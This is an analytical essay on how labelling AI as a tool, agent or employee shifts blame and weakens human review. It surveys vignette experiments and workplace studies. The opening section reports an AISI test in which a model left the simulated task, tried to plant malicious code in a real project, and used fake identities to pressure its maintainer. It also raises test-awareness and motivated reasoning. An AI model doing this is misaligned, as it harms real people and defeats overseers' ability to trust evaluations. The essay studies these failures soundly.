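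In July 2026, AISI was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Some went beyond the challenge and acted on the real internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In ten of the 122 runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

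AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, attributes the action to the model. It says an AI agent "took autonomous, unsanctioned action" and showed "potentially deceptive behaviours", though nobody had instructed it to deceive. AISI also acknowledges its own part. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the task. AISI wrote that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and that the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had been given what it needed.

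AISI uses the word "unsanctioned" even though it admits that it hadn't told the agent to avoid the open internet or to leave real people alone. It says such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. People treat human representatives the same way. The gallery doesn't tell its buyer not to threaten the other bidders, but if she threatens them, nobody will think she had permission. AISI had expected the software to respect similar unstated limits.

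Anthropic's first statement was mainly about testing. It said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the model "took a series of unauthorized actions" and that it "had been deliberately given internet access". In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used AISI's word, "unsanctioned", which it defined as going beyond the evaluation's intended scope. It again mentioned the internet access and the missing safeguards, and said that open access had been AISI's standard practice at the time but no longer was.

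The two organisations agree about what the model did and how AISI had set up the test, but they differ in emphasis. AISI writes "we deliberately granted internet access", while Anthropic writes that the model "had been" given it. Anthropic's wording makes the decision less prominent, though the surrounding sentences make clear whose test it was.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a harsher description than one might expect from the company that made it. People normally say this of moral agents, and Chesterman might worry that saying it of a model lets somebody avoid responsibility. Here it does little to protect Anthropic, because an employer can say that a dishonest employee deceived them too, but when a model is dishonest, people ask how its developer trained it.

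In October AISI (2026) added another description, "failures of model alignment". AISI defines a model as aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. This description draws attention to the developer, while the mistakes in the set-up draw attention to AISI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) consider both in the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They write that alignment is only one safeguard, and that testers must also make it impossible for a model to cause harm if it tries. They suspect the model of "motivated reasoning" because it often gave poor reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

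In a simulated repeat of the incident, the researchers added a section to the model's notes telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. An instruction therefore limits an agent's authority less reliably than taking away its access does. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested. A principal can learn little from a trial run if the agent behaves well only because it suspects a test.

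Other accounts focused on different actors. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that an agent built by Anthropic had done all this "without human instruction". The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, defended the experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start.

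On Feng and colleagues' scale, AISI was an observer. It had an off switch and ended every run within an hour of the first alert. But the actions had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because nobody was watching the agents. AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and that they limit in advance how far it could get. This advice treats the model as an autonomous decision maker in the engineering sense but leaves responsibility with the people who run the test.

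### Who authorised the second payment

If the invoice system is an agent, the firm is its principal and has to answer for what the system does within its authority. The firm had authorised the system to recommend payments, and it recommended one, so nobody can excuse the second payment by saying that the agent exceeded its authority. The question becomes whether the firm delegated the work sensibly. The finance manager has to explain this to the directors, provided that he had the power to change how the system worked.

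The clerk was an approver, and an approver is supposed to hear from the agent only about failures, serious risks and actions that need permission. This clerk heard about all 300 invoices, so the risky one looked like the rest. The manager could have let the system pay small invoices from regular suppliers by itself and send the clerk only large payments and possible duplicates. If that left 20 approvals in an eight-hour day, the clerk would have had 24 minutes for each instead of 96 seconds. The system would have had more authority, and the clerk would probably have checked the $40,000 payment more carefully.

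Under this arrangement, small duplicate payments could go out without anyone seeing them, so someone would have to check a sample, and the system would need access to past payments. But if the manager could have arranged the work this way and never considered it, he deserves more of the blame than the clerk. The developer's share of the blame is the same as on the tool view.

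## Does the name change whom people blame?

If people reasoned consistently from each metaphor, they would blame mainly the clerk for the $40,000 mistake when the system is called an exoskeleton, and mainly the manager for the same mistake when it is called an agent. Psychologists have begun to test whether people judge this way, usually with vignettes, which are short invented stories about something that goes wrong. They randomly assign people to read different versions and ask them to rate how responsible each party is.

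A vignette can vary the system's label, which is the word for the system, or its role, which is what the story says the system did, decided or had permission to do. "The AI agent recommended the payment" and "The AI tool recommended the payment" differ only in the label. "The AI system made the payment without asking anyone" describes a different role, and a reader who then blames the system more is responding to that new fact rather than to the label. A company that starts calling its product an agent usually also announces what the product can now do on its own, so press releases rarely change only the label. Experiments can vary the label and the role separately, but most so far have not.

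### The portrait at Christie's

In October 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture. Obvious told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". The collective had apparently adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, who received nothing.

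*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) turned the episode into a vignette with four human parties. A technologist created the learning algorithm, an artist used it to train a picture-making program, a curator chose the picture and took it to auction, and a crowd made the images the program learned from. The technologist roughly corresponds to a developer and the artist to a user. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it violated copyright law and led to a fine.

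About 320 people took part in the main experiment. Half read about a human artist who used AI as a tool, and half read about an AI artist that acted independently, in language that made it sound human. The second group held the AI and the technologist more responsible, and the human artist less. Each shift was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When dividing a reward or fine of $400,000 among the humans, the second group also gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. Overall, people still considered the human artist the most responsible.

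Wasserziehr and other defenders of the tool metaphor predict that humanising AI will help its creators avoid responsibility. In this experiment, humanising the algorithm led people to assign more responsibility to its creator and less to its user. Perhaps readers who think a program acted by itself become more interested in who made it than in who used it. The prediction may still hold for other products, but those who make it need to specify which people will benefit.

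The experiment can't show that the word "agent" had this effect, because the two versions also gave the AI different roles. In one, a person manipulated it, and in the other, it acted independently. Epstein and colleagues point this out and ask for research that separates humanlike language from agent-like behaviour.

### Dr. A.I. and the dangerous cure

The grammar of an account can change how much people blame someone for the same accident. In an earlier experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin and set fire to a tablecloth. Some read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". Those who read that she toppled it blamed her more and thought she should pay more.

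Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this with software. In their story, a language model called "Dr. A.I.", released by the company Health A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The versions differ in a little more than grammar, because the agent version says Dr. A.I. "tried" to give good advice from what it "knew", while the instrument version says it "was designed" to do so from the company's data.

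The researchers recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished and remembered the story. On a scale up to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The average rating for the patients also differed by no more than a point between the two versions. The company's average was slightly higher in the agent version, at 72.1 against 69.3.

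Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that the effect of the wording depended on how much experience with AI the students said they had. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience did not. This interaction had a p-value of 0.032, meaning that one at least this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time if experience made no difference to the wording's effect. Their explanation is that people who don't know how AI works adopt whatever picture of it the wording suggests, while people who know more already have their own.

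The idea is sensible, and the researchers predicted the interaction, but the evidence for it is thin. They compared several models for each party's ratings and kept the ones that fitted best, which makes a chance result more likely. They also did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. The "more experienced" students were not very experienced, since the median student rated their own experience at 10 out of 100.

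Petersen and Almor's conclusion about the company is harder to accept. They say the agent version made readers hold the company less responsible whatever their experience, but on average those readers held it more responsible. In a model with an interaction between wording and experience, the estimated effect of the wording applies only to readers at one level of experience, so it can't support a claim about all readers.

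Wording may still have an effect, even though the averages were equal. Ratings of the AI were scattered across the scale, with clusters at 0, 50 and 100. With so much variation and so few people, the true average difference could be anything from about 12 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The results justify a larger experiment, but they are too uncertain to support telling companies that their grammar lets them escape blame.

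### Who decided to rob the bank

The effects are much larger when researchers change what the AI decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies with British and American adults about the hacking of several hundred bank accounts, involving a man called Henry Brown and an AI system. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

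In one version Brown orders the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In a third the AI chooses the goal as well, after inferring that money would increase its influence. In a later study, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking.

| What happens | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
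|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the human to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Just over 50 people read each of the original versions, and about 80 read each of the swapped ones. When the AI did the hacking, readers blamed it 27 points more if it had also chosen the method, though it broke into the same bank either way. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. The change in Brown's blame is harder to interpret. He is "a malicious user" with a criminal plan in one version and has no criminal intention in the next, so readers had a good reason to blame him less whatever the AI did.

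The role reversal shows that people judge humans and software differently. A person who chose to hack the bank got 94 points of blame, while an AI that made the same choice got 74. A person who merely carried out an order got 87, and an AI that did so got 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers see a person as free to refuse an order and a machine as much less free. People also blamed Brown more for making a vague request of the AI (50) than they blamed the AI for making the same request of him (26).

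Another study added the developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose hacking, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Readers gave the developer 82 points of blame and Brown only 36, down from 50 in the story without a developer. The AI's blame fell by about 5 points, which could easily be chance. Brown's blame fell even though the new story also said that he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, against the developer's instructions.

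The developer had done something wrong in every version, so the study can't show how people would judge a careful developer. The comparison with the earlier story also uses separately recruited participants. But if the comparison is right, leaving the maker out of an account of an accident, as the exoskeleton metaphor tends to do, probably increases the blame on the user, even if the account makes no claim about the user.

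Blame may also depend on how many parts a story divides the AI into. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the system had chosen the crime, Brown's blame fell to 28, while the language model got 70 and the tool 79. Brown's request and the losses were the same as before, but readers could now blame two components as well as Brown.

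The system was called an "AI" in all of these stories, so its name doesn't explain the differences in the table. The wording does contribute to them, since in the story where the AI chooses hacking, it "took the initiative" and "figured out on its own" what to do. Petersen and Almor were testing this kind of language. But the gaps are so large that the phrasing seems unlikely to account for most of the difference.

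### A human partner or a machine

People who work beside AI may worry that they will take the blame for its mistakes. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found some support for this worry in four studies with 1,801 people. The stories used in the studies all concern a two-member bank team that assesses loan applications. One member is human, and the other is either an AI system or a second human. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, and nothing in the story indicates which member caused it.

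In the first study, 302 people imagined themselves on the team, which had discriminated against some of its clients. They rated who was more responsible on a slider from 0 (their partner) to 100 (themselves). The average rating was 40.8 for people with a human partner and 47.8 for people with an AI partner. In the other three studies, the difference was between 9 and 14 points. It appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else, and for both misfiled paperwork and falsified financial information.

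Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the AI as less free to decide. In the second study they asked which team member had more independence and choice, and the answers statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. People also attributed much less of a mind to the AI, but this didn't explain the difference. These analyses are correlational, and people answered the questions about freedom after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted those answers to fit. The researchers also did not preregister the studies by publishing their analysis plan beforehand.

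Because the slider has only two ends, it can't show whether people hold the human more responsible beside an AI or hold the AI less responsible than they would a human partner. In the first study, people still leaned slightly towards blaming the AI over themselves, since 47.8 is below the middle. One of the three slider questions in the second study asked who should take most of the punishment. A participant who agreed with Bryson that punishing software is pointless would move that slider towards the human without necessarily thinking the human had done anything wrong.

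The experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues is the closest in setting to the colleague metaphor, but it doesn't test the metaphor. Every participant read that the human was "teamed up" with the AI or another employee, and none read that the human simply used an AI system. The results therefore show what happens when a machine takes a colleague's place, but not whether calling it a colleague matters.

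### Even a tool can share the blame

People can call something a tool and still hold it responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people stories about a driver and an AI assistant that could warn of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either on or off, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants used a 200-point slider to rate how far they agreed that each party was responsible.

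After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the car avoided a crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher with it on than off, and it got about as much credit as the driver. Yet participants consistently agreed that the assistant was a tool. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference.

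It's hardly surprising that a warning system gets more responsibility when it is on than when it does nothing. The more interesting comparison is with a follow-up in which 194 people read nearly the same crash story, but with a warning system that didn't use AI. That system gained no responsibility from being on, and ended up 110 points behind the driver. (The driver's own rating was 17 points lower with it on, so the contrast is clearer for the devices than for the drivers.)

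Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the label "AI", because both devices gave the driver the same kind of warning. Longin and colleagues suggest that people attribute some intention to anything they believe is intelligent, even if they would call it a tool when asked. If so, a company that renames its AI agent a tool may change what people say about it more than whom they blame. But readers could also have assumed that the AI system was more capable, in which case the label changed their idea of the device's role.

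The researchers doubt that the word "assistant" explains their results, because people treated a talking assistant no differently from a vibrating one. This comparison is a weak test because both versions used the word. They acknowledge that future studies could vary how the system is presented.

### Tony plays the guitar

Developers can also humanise a system by giving it a name and a personality. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied how people share out blame when they see an AI as having a mind. In one experiment, 163 people read one or two stories about an AI that behaved badly, for example by putting high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. The AI was described to half of the participants simply as an AI, and to the others as Tay, a tall man of 30 who likes hiking and coffee, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Those who read about Tay rated the AI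 about two-thirds of a point more at fault on a seven-point scale, but they didn't blame the programmers, the company or the government any less.

A further experiment with 101 people did find less blame for the company when the AI had a name and human traits. In the scenario, an AI had shown violent videos to small children. One version called it Tony and described it as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties. They gave Tony a larger share than the nameless AI, and they gave the company a smaller share when the AI was Tony. Both differences were statistically significant only because Joo tested for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would have given p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05.

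Part of this is explained by how people were asked to assign blame. If responsibility has to add up to 100%, any point given to Tony is taken from somebody else, whereas on separate scales people can blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less. Joo recognises this and advises caution about the idea that companies can use AI as a scapegoat. In both experiments the AI got less blame than the company, even when it was described as having hobbies.

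A fixed total can't be the whole explanation, though, because Henry Brown's blame fell when the developer was added to the story, even though people rated each party's blame on a separate scale. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether each was a human or a machine.

Across three studies, Meier and colleagues had 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, a human and a machine acted independently, and either might break a norm (a rule or accepted standard of conduct). Readers blamed whoever broke the norm more than whoever followed it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines.

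### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement among these experiments comes from differences in what each team varied and what it used for comparison. Depending on the experiment, AI appears to take blame away from people, add to it, or get the same treatment as they do.

| Experiment | What varied | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Language and role together | AI as a tool | More responsibility for the AI and technologist, less for the artist |
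| Petersen and Almor | Grammar and a few verbs | The same AI as an instrument | No clear difference on average |
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the crime | The same AI following orders | The AI gets more blame when it chooses |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Kind of partner | A human partner | More responsibility for the human beside an AI |
| Longin and colleagues | Whether the assistant was on | The same assistant switched off | More responsibility for the AI, less for the driver |
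| Joo | Human traits | The same AI without them | More blame for the AI, less for the company only with a fixed total |
| Meier and colleagues | Who broke a norm | A party that followed it | More blame for the norm-breaker, human or machine |

Longin and colleagues found that an AI reduces the human's responsibility, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that it increases it. Both can be right if they compare working with AI to different things. Suppose people would give a clerk 90 points of responsibility for a mistake made alone, 70 for one made with an AI system, and 60 for one made with a human colleague. Working with AI then lowers the clerk's responsibility by 20 points compared with working alone, but raises it by 10 compared with working with a human. These numbers are invented, but the real results fit this order. So does the role reversal, in which the AI usually got less blame than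 a person in the same position.

The experiments also differ in how much readers know about the mistake. Readers of Meier and colleagues' stories know who broke a norm, and Carro and Lagnado's readers know who chose the crime. In the bank teams, nobody knows who made the mistake, so people may fall back on a general belief that machines carry out what humans decide. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse if a story gave the AI broad authority, which is roughly what happened when Henry Brown's AI chose to hack the bank.

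The remaining disagreement is between Carro and Lagnado, whose readers blamed a person 20 points more than an AI for the same decision to commit a crime, and Meier and colleagues, who found that breaking a norm added about as much blame for a machine as for a human. The second finding is about added blame, so blame for the human and the machine could still start at different levels. It may also matter that Meier and colleagues' human and machine acted independently, whereas Brown and the AI in Carro and Lagnado's story gave each other instructions. Nobody has tested both kinds of story with the same people and the same questions.

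The evidence that an AI's role affects blame is much stronger than the evidence that its label does. Letting the AI choose the crime raised its blame by about 0.9 standard deviations. The tool and agent versions of the art story differed by less than half as much, and part of that difference probably also came from the role. When Petersen and Almor changed little besides the grammar, the averages were nearly the same. This fits the research on political messages, where metaphorical words alone had an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations.

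A label could still affect blame by suggesting what role the AI played. Someone who reads only that "an AI agent paid the invoice twice" may assume that no human approved it, because agents work while people are away. If readers use the label to fill in missing details, it should matter most in headlines and short incident reports, and much less to an investigator who has read the logs.

### How to test the name by itself

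The invoice case would make a good experiment. Every reader would learn that the firm had paid $40,000 twice, but half would read that the system was a "tool" and half that it was an "agent". The story would also come in three forms. In one, the system recommends the payment and a clerk approves it. In another, the system makes the payment alone, under rules that the finance manager set. The third leaves out who approved the payment. The rest of the wording would stay the same, and verbs such as "tried" or "decided" would describe the system in every version or in none.

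Readers would rate the clerk, the manager, the firm, the developer and the system on separate scales, with different questions about who caused the loss, who did wrong and who should pay. They would then divide the $40,000 among the parties, because the shares of a real loss must add up to the total. Finally, they would say whether they thought a human had approved the payment, which would show whether the word "agent" had led them to assume the system had a different role.

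Such an experiment would need far more people than any study so far has had. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 1,600 readers per version, or nearly 10,000 for all six. Detecting a difference of 0.04 would take about 10,000 per version. The researchers should also publish their choice of main comparison before collecting data, so that they can't search afterward for a group of readers in which the label happened to have an effect.

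If the label mattered only when the story left out who approved the payment, firms could largely remove the effect by naming the approver in every incident report. If "agent" still moved blame away from the clerk when readers knew the clerk had clicked "approve", the word would be distorting their judgement, and critics of humanlike names would have much better evidence than they have now. If the label made no measurable difference in any version of the story, a firm worried about unfair blame would do better to focus on who approves what.

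People who rate strangers in a story risk nothing, unlike a manager who has to discipline a clerk or complain to a supplier. A large company could test whether the name changes whom its own reviewers blame, much as Kropp's experiment at BCG presented an AI system as an employee. The company could give each reviewer the same old incident report, varying only what the system is called, and ask whom to question first.

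## Do the people in charge still check the work, and can they?

A name that hardly changes whom people blame after a mistake could still make them check the work less carefully beforehand. All six framings depend on a person to catch errors, such as the carpenter who inspects her own joint or the principal who reviews what an agent did. That person has to be willing to check and have enough time, information and power to do it properly. The evidence that a name affects willingness comes mainly from one experiment and is weaker than much of the press coverage suggests. There is more reason to worry that people can't check even when they want to.

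### A direct report called ALEX-3

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives who work in human resources or finance. (Emma Wiles also led the exoskeleton experiment, and her three co-authors work for BCG's research arm.) Of these managers, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a "work chart", which shows people and AI together. These are shares of managers rather than of companies, and the managers came from a commercial network of experts, so they may not be typical.

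Companies that put AI on the org chart use more than one metaphor for it. Among managers at these companies, 51% said their company presents AI as a teammate, and 76% said it presents AI as a tool.

Wiles and colleagues explain what they mean by an AI employee with an invented example, Heath Ledger, which works in accounts payable. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to approve, reject or hold each invoice, but a human manager has to sign off before the company pays. Heath Ledger is practically the same as the invoice system, except that it has a job title and a monthly performance review.

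About a week after the survey, in January 2026, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers got budgets and human resources managers got job descriptions. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

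- The manager had produced them with an AI tool.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them.

Alex and ALEX-3 both reported to the manager, had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart.

The accounts differ in more than whether they call the AI a tool or an employee. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using it, while those in the employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably trust a longer record. In the tool version, the manager also helped with the drafting. The experiment therefore tests the whole presentation, as a company would use it, and can't isolate the effect of the word "employee".

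### What the managers missed

A reviewer can go wrong by missing errors or by flagging passages that are fine. Recall is the share of the errors that the reviewer catches, and precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that point to real errors. Wiles and colleagues combine the two in a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 8 of them correctly. Her precision is 0.8, her recall is 0.4 and her F1 is 0.53. F1 is below the ordinary average of 0.6 because it gives more weight to the lower number. A manager can't get a high score by flagging every line, because her precision would fall sharply.

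Across all the managers, calling the author an AI employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The average F1 was about 0.48 in both groups. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The descriptions did make a difference among managers whose companies already list AI agents on a chart. Accuracy, measured by F1, was 0.44 in the tool group and about 0.07 lower among those who read about ALEX-3. Half of the tool group asked for someone else to review the documents too, and that share was 22 percentage points higher in the ALEX-3 group. When managers divided accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI, the ALEX-3 group gave themselves about 9 percentage points less and the AI about 8 more. Accuracy didn't fall comparably among managers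 who read about the human Alex, so the effect doesn't seem to come simply from supervising an employee.

One manager said in an interview that nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, but that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles made the same point in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. She said that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe Steve made it.

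Wiles and colleagues argue that the description works only where the company has made it credible. A manager who has never seen software on an organisation chart may treat "AI employee" as a figure of speech, while one who sees it there every day may take it literally. This is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. The paper doesn't give the size of the subgroup. If it was 23% of those analysed, as in the survey, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description. The estimated effect on F1 differs by 0.08 between the two kinds of company, but anything from 0.01 to 0.16 would fit the data. The corresponding differences for accountability are significant only at the looser 10% level.

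The trial also didn't randomly assign managers to companies with AI on the organisation chart, so something else about these companies, which are larger on average, might explain the result. The researchers checked whether company size, working in the technology industry or using AI daily produced the same pattern, and none did. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three descriptions and the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team planned this comparison before seeing the data. The result is worth testing again with several hundred managers from such companies.

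### How 16% of a subgroup became everyone

The drop of 0.07 from 0.44 is 16%, and the rise of 22 points from 50% is 44%. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reported both percentages as if they described managers in general, and misreported 23% of managers as 23% of firms. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) also wrote that managers tended to check less carefully when they believed an AI employee had produced the documents. Other accounts were more careful, such as Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, which says that the overall differences were insignificant and that the 16% applies to the subgroup.

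It is easy to see how this happened. The paper's summary gives the striking percentages in a sentence that opens with the condition about organisation charts, and a reporter who shortens the sentence loses the condition. The finding about everyone else is that nothing much changed, which supplies no number for a headline. (These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. HCAMag describes a version from July that gives the same 16% for the same subgroup.)

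Asking for another review was usually the right decision in the experiment, which rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking when they had caught more. Most caught fewer than half. Reports still tend to treat the extra requests as a way of avoiding work, and Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". But in the subgroup, the managers who read about ALEX-3 made the right decision more often than those in the tool group, by about 17 points, even though they checked less well. In a real company, asking for another review helps only if the next reviewer checks more carefully than the first one did.

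Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the co-authors, thinks people who work with humanised AI relax because they feel they can shift accountability to it (Fortune, 2026). Workers may also check less for reasons unrelated to names. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who decides rationally how much to delegate and how much to check. Checking takes effort from the worker, while the employer cares about the result, so even an unbiased worker may check less than the employer would like. In the model, a tiny difference in two workers' checking ability can lead them to behave very differently. If the model is roughly right, a firm that removes its AI from the organisation chart will still have people who find it sensible not to check its work.

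The most worrying result in the experiment is that managers in the tool group caught an average of only 41% of the errors, though they had every reason to see the drafts as their own work. They had four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five. Changing the description of the drafts' author moved accuracy by a few points in some companies, but managers missed more than half of the errors under every description.

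### The light at Three Mile Island

People may still blame a reviewer for missing an error that almost anyone would have missed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several famous accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because a human who had little control takes the blame.

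One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and the reactor's core overheated.

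A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Someone who reads only the first conclusion will blame the operators and overlook whoever designed a light that showed a command had been sent as though it had been carried out.

The invoice system may have a similar fault, since its screen might not show the clerk whether the system searched past payments before recommending a new one.

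*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's term to a closer case. An AI agent that services loans proposes freezing customers' accounts, and a human reviews 300 proposals a day and approves the freezes. The paper argues that the reviewer has neither the information nor the authority to prevent a failure, and that the approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed. It recommends correcting the earlier step, where the agent started relying on a guess about the customer, instead of asking a tired human to catch the consequences.

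The term "crumple zone" fits only when the person had little control. It is easy to overuse, since any employee who makes a mistake with a computer could claim to be one. A clerk who had ten minutes per invoice and a red warning on the screen would have had plenty of control, and blaming that clerk would be fair.

### The people who have to explain

How much control people have depends on where a firm places the AI in its decisions. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers and watched them use their AI systems. They sorted the systems into three roles according to who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

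In the assistant role, the AI makes suggestions and the worker decides. All six doctors in the study worked this way, and their complaints were about whether the software gave them what they needed to check its suggestions. A radiologist wanted it to warn him when an image was unlike its training images, or when the scan was too coarse for it to find a bleed reliably. He also pointed out that experts and trainees saw the same explanation, although experts want a quick signal and trainees need the reasoning.

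In the arbiter role, the AI makes a decision and the worker has to explain it. Five bank employees had to tell customers about loan decisions made by an automated system. One employee described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could say was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Others knew that some bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster and thought the system had judged them too harshly, but they had little opportunity to add that information or correct the result.

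When AI takes the manager role, everyone is expected to follow its output. Software assigned stations to two workers at a restaurant chain, and someone came round to check that the staff followed the assignments. A recruiting director could in principle disagree with his system's recommendations, but he said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues call the common problem an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still answer for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. Each role came from a different kind of workplace, so some apparent effects of the role may instead come from working in a hospital or a bank.

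The roles depend on how the firm arranges the work and have little to do with what it calls the software. A firm could call its system an assistant and still use it as a manager. In the invoice case, the clerk officially decides. But if approving takes one click and rejecting means writing a justification and annoying a supplier, the clerk is in much the same position as the recruiting director. Someone at the firm or the developer chose to make approving easier than rejecting.

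A longer study, *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), shows what people do when they can't overrule a decision at all. Mayer followed loan consultants at a large German bank from 2019 to 2025, Karačić shadowed seed sorters at a plant-breeding company, and van den Broek shadowed recruiters at a consumer goods firm with more than 200,000 employees. In total, they held 139 interviews and informal conversations. In all three workplaces, management had given AI a decision that experts used to make, and the experts still had to present the AI's decisions to the customers or managers they served.

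The bank's system gave its consultants a short list of reasons for each rejection, but the reasons often made no sense to them. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), the same team's account of the research, the system might cite an "unstable financial situation" when the customer had a steady income and no open loans. Many consultants didn't want to admit they were confused, so they gave customers familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when the system had not used them. Customers noticed that the reasons didn't fit, and some moved to another bank.

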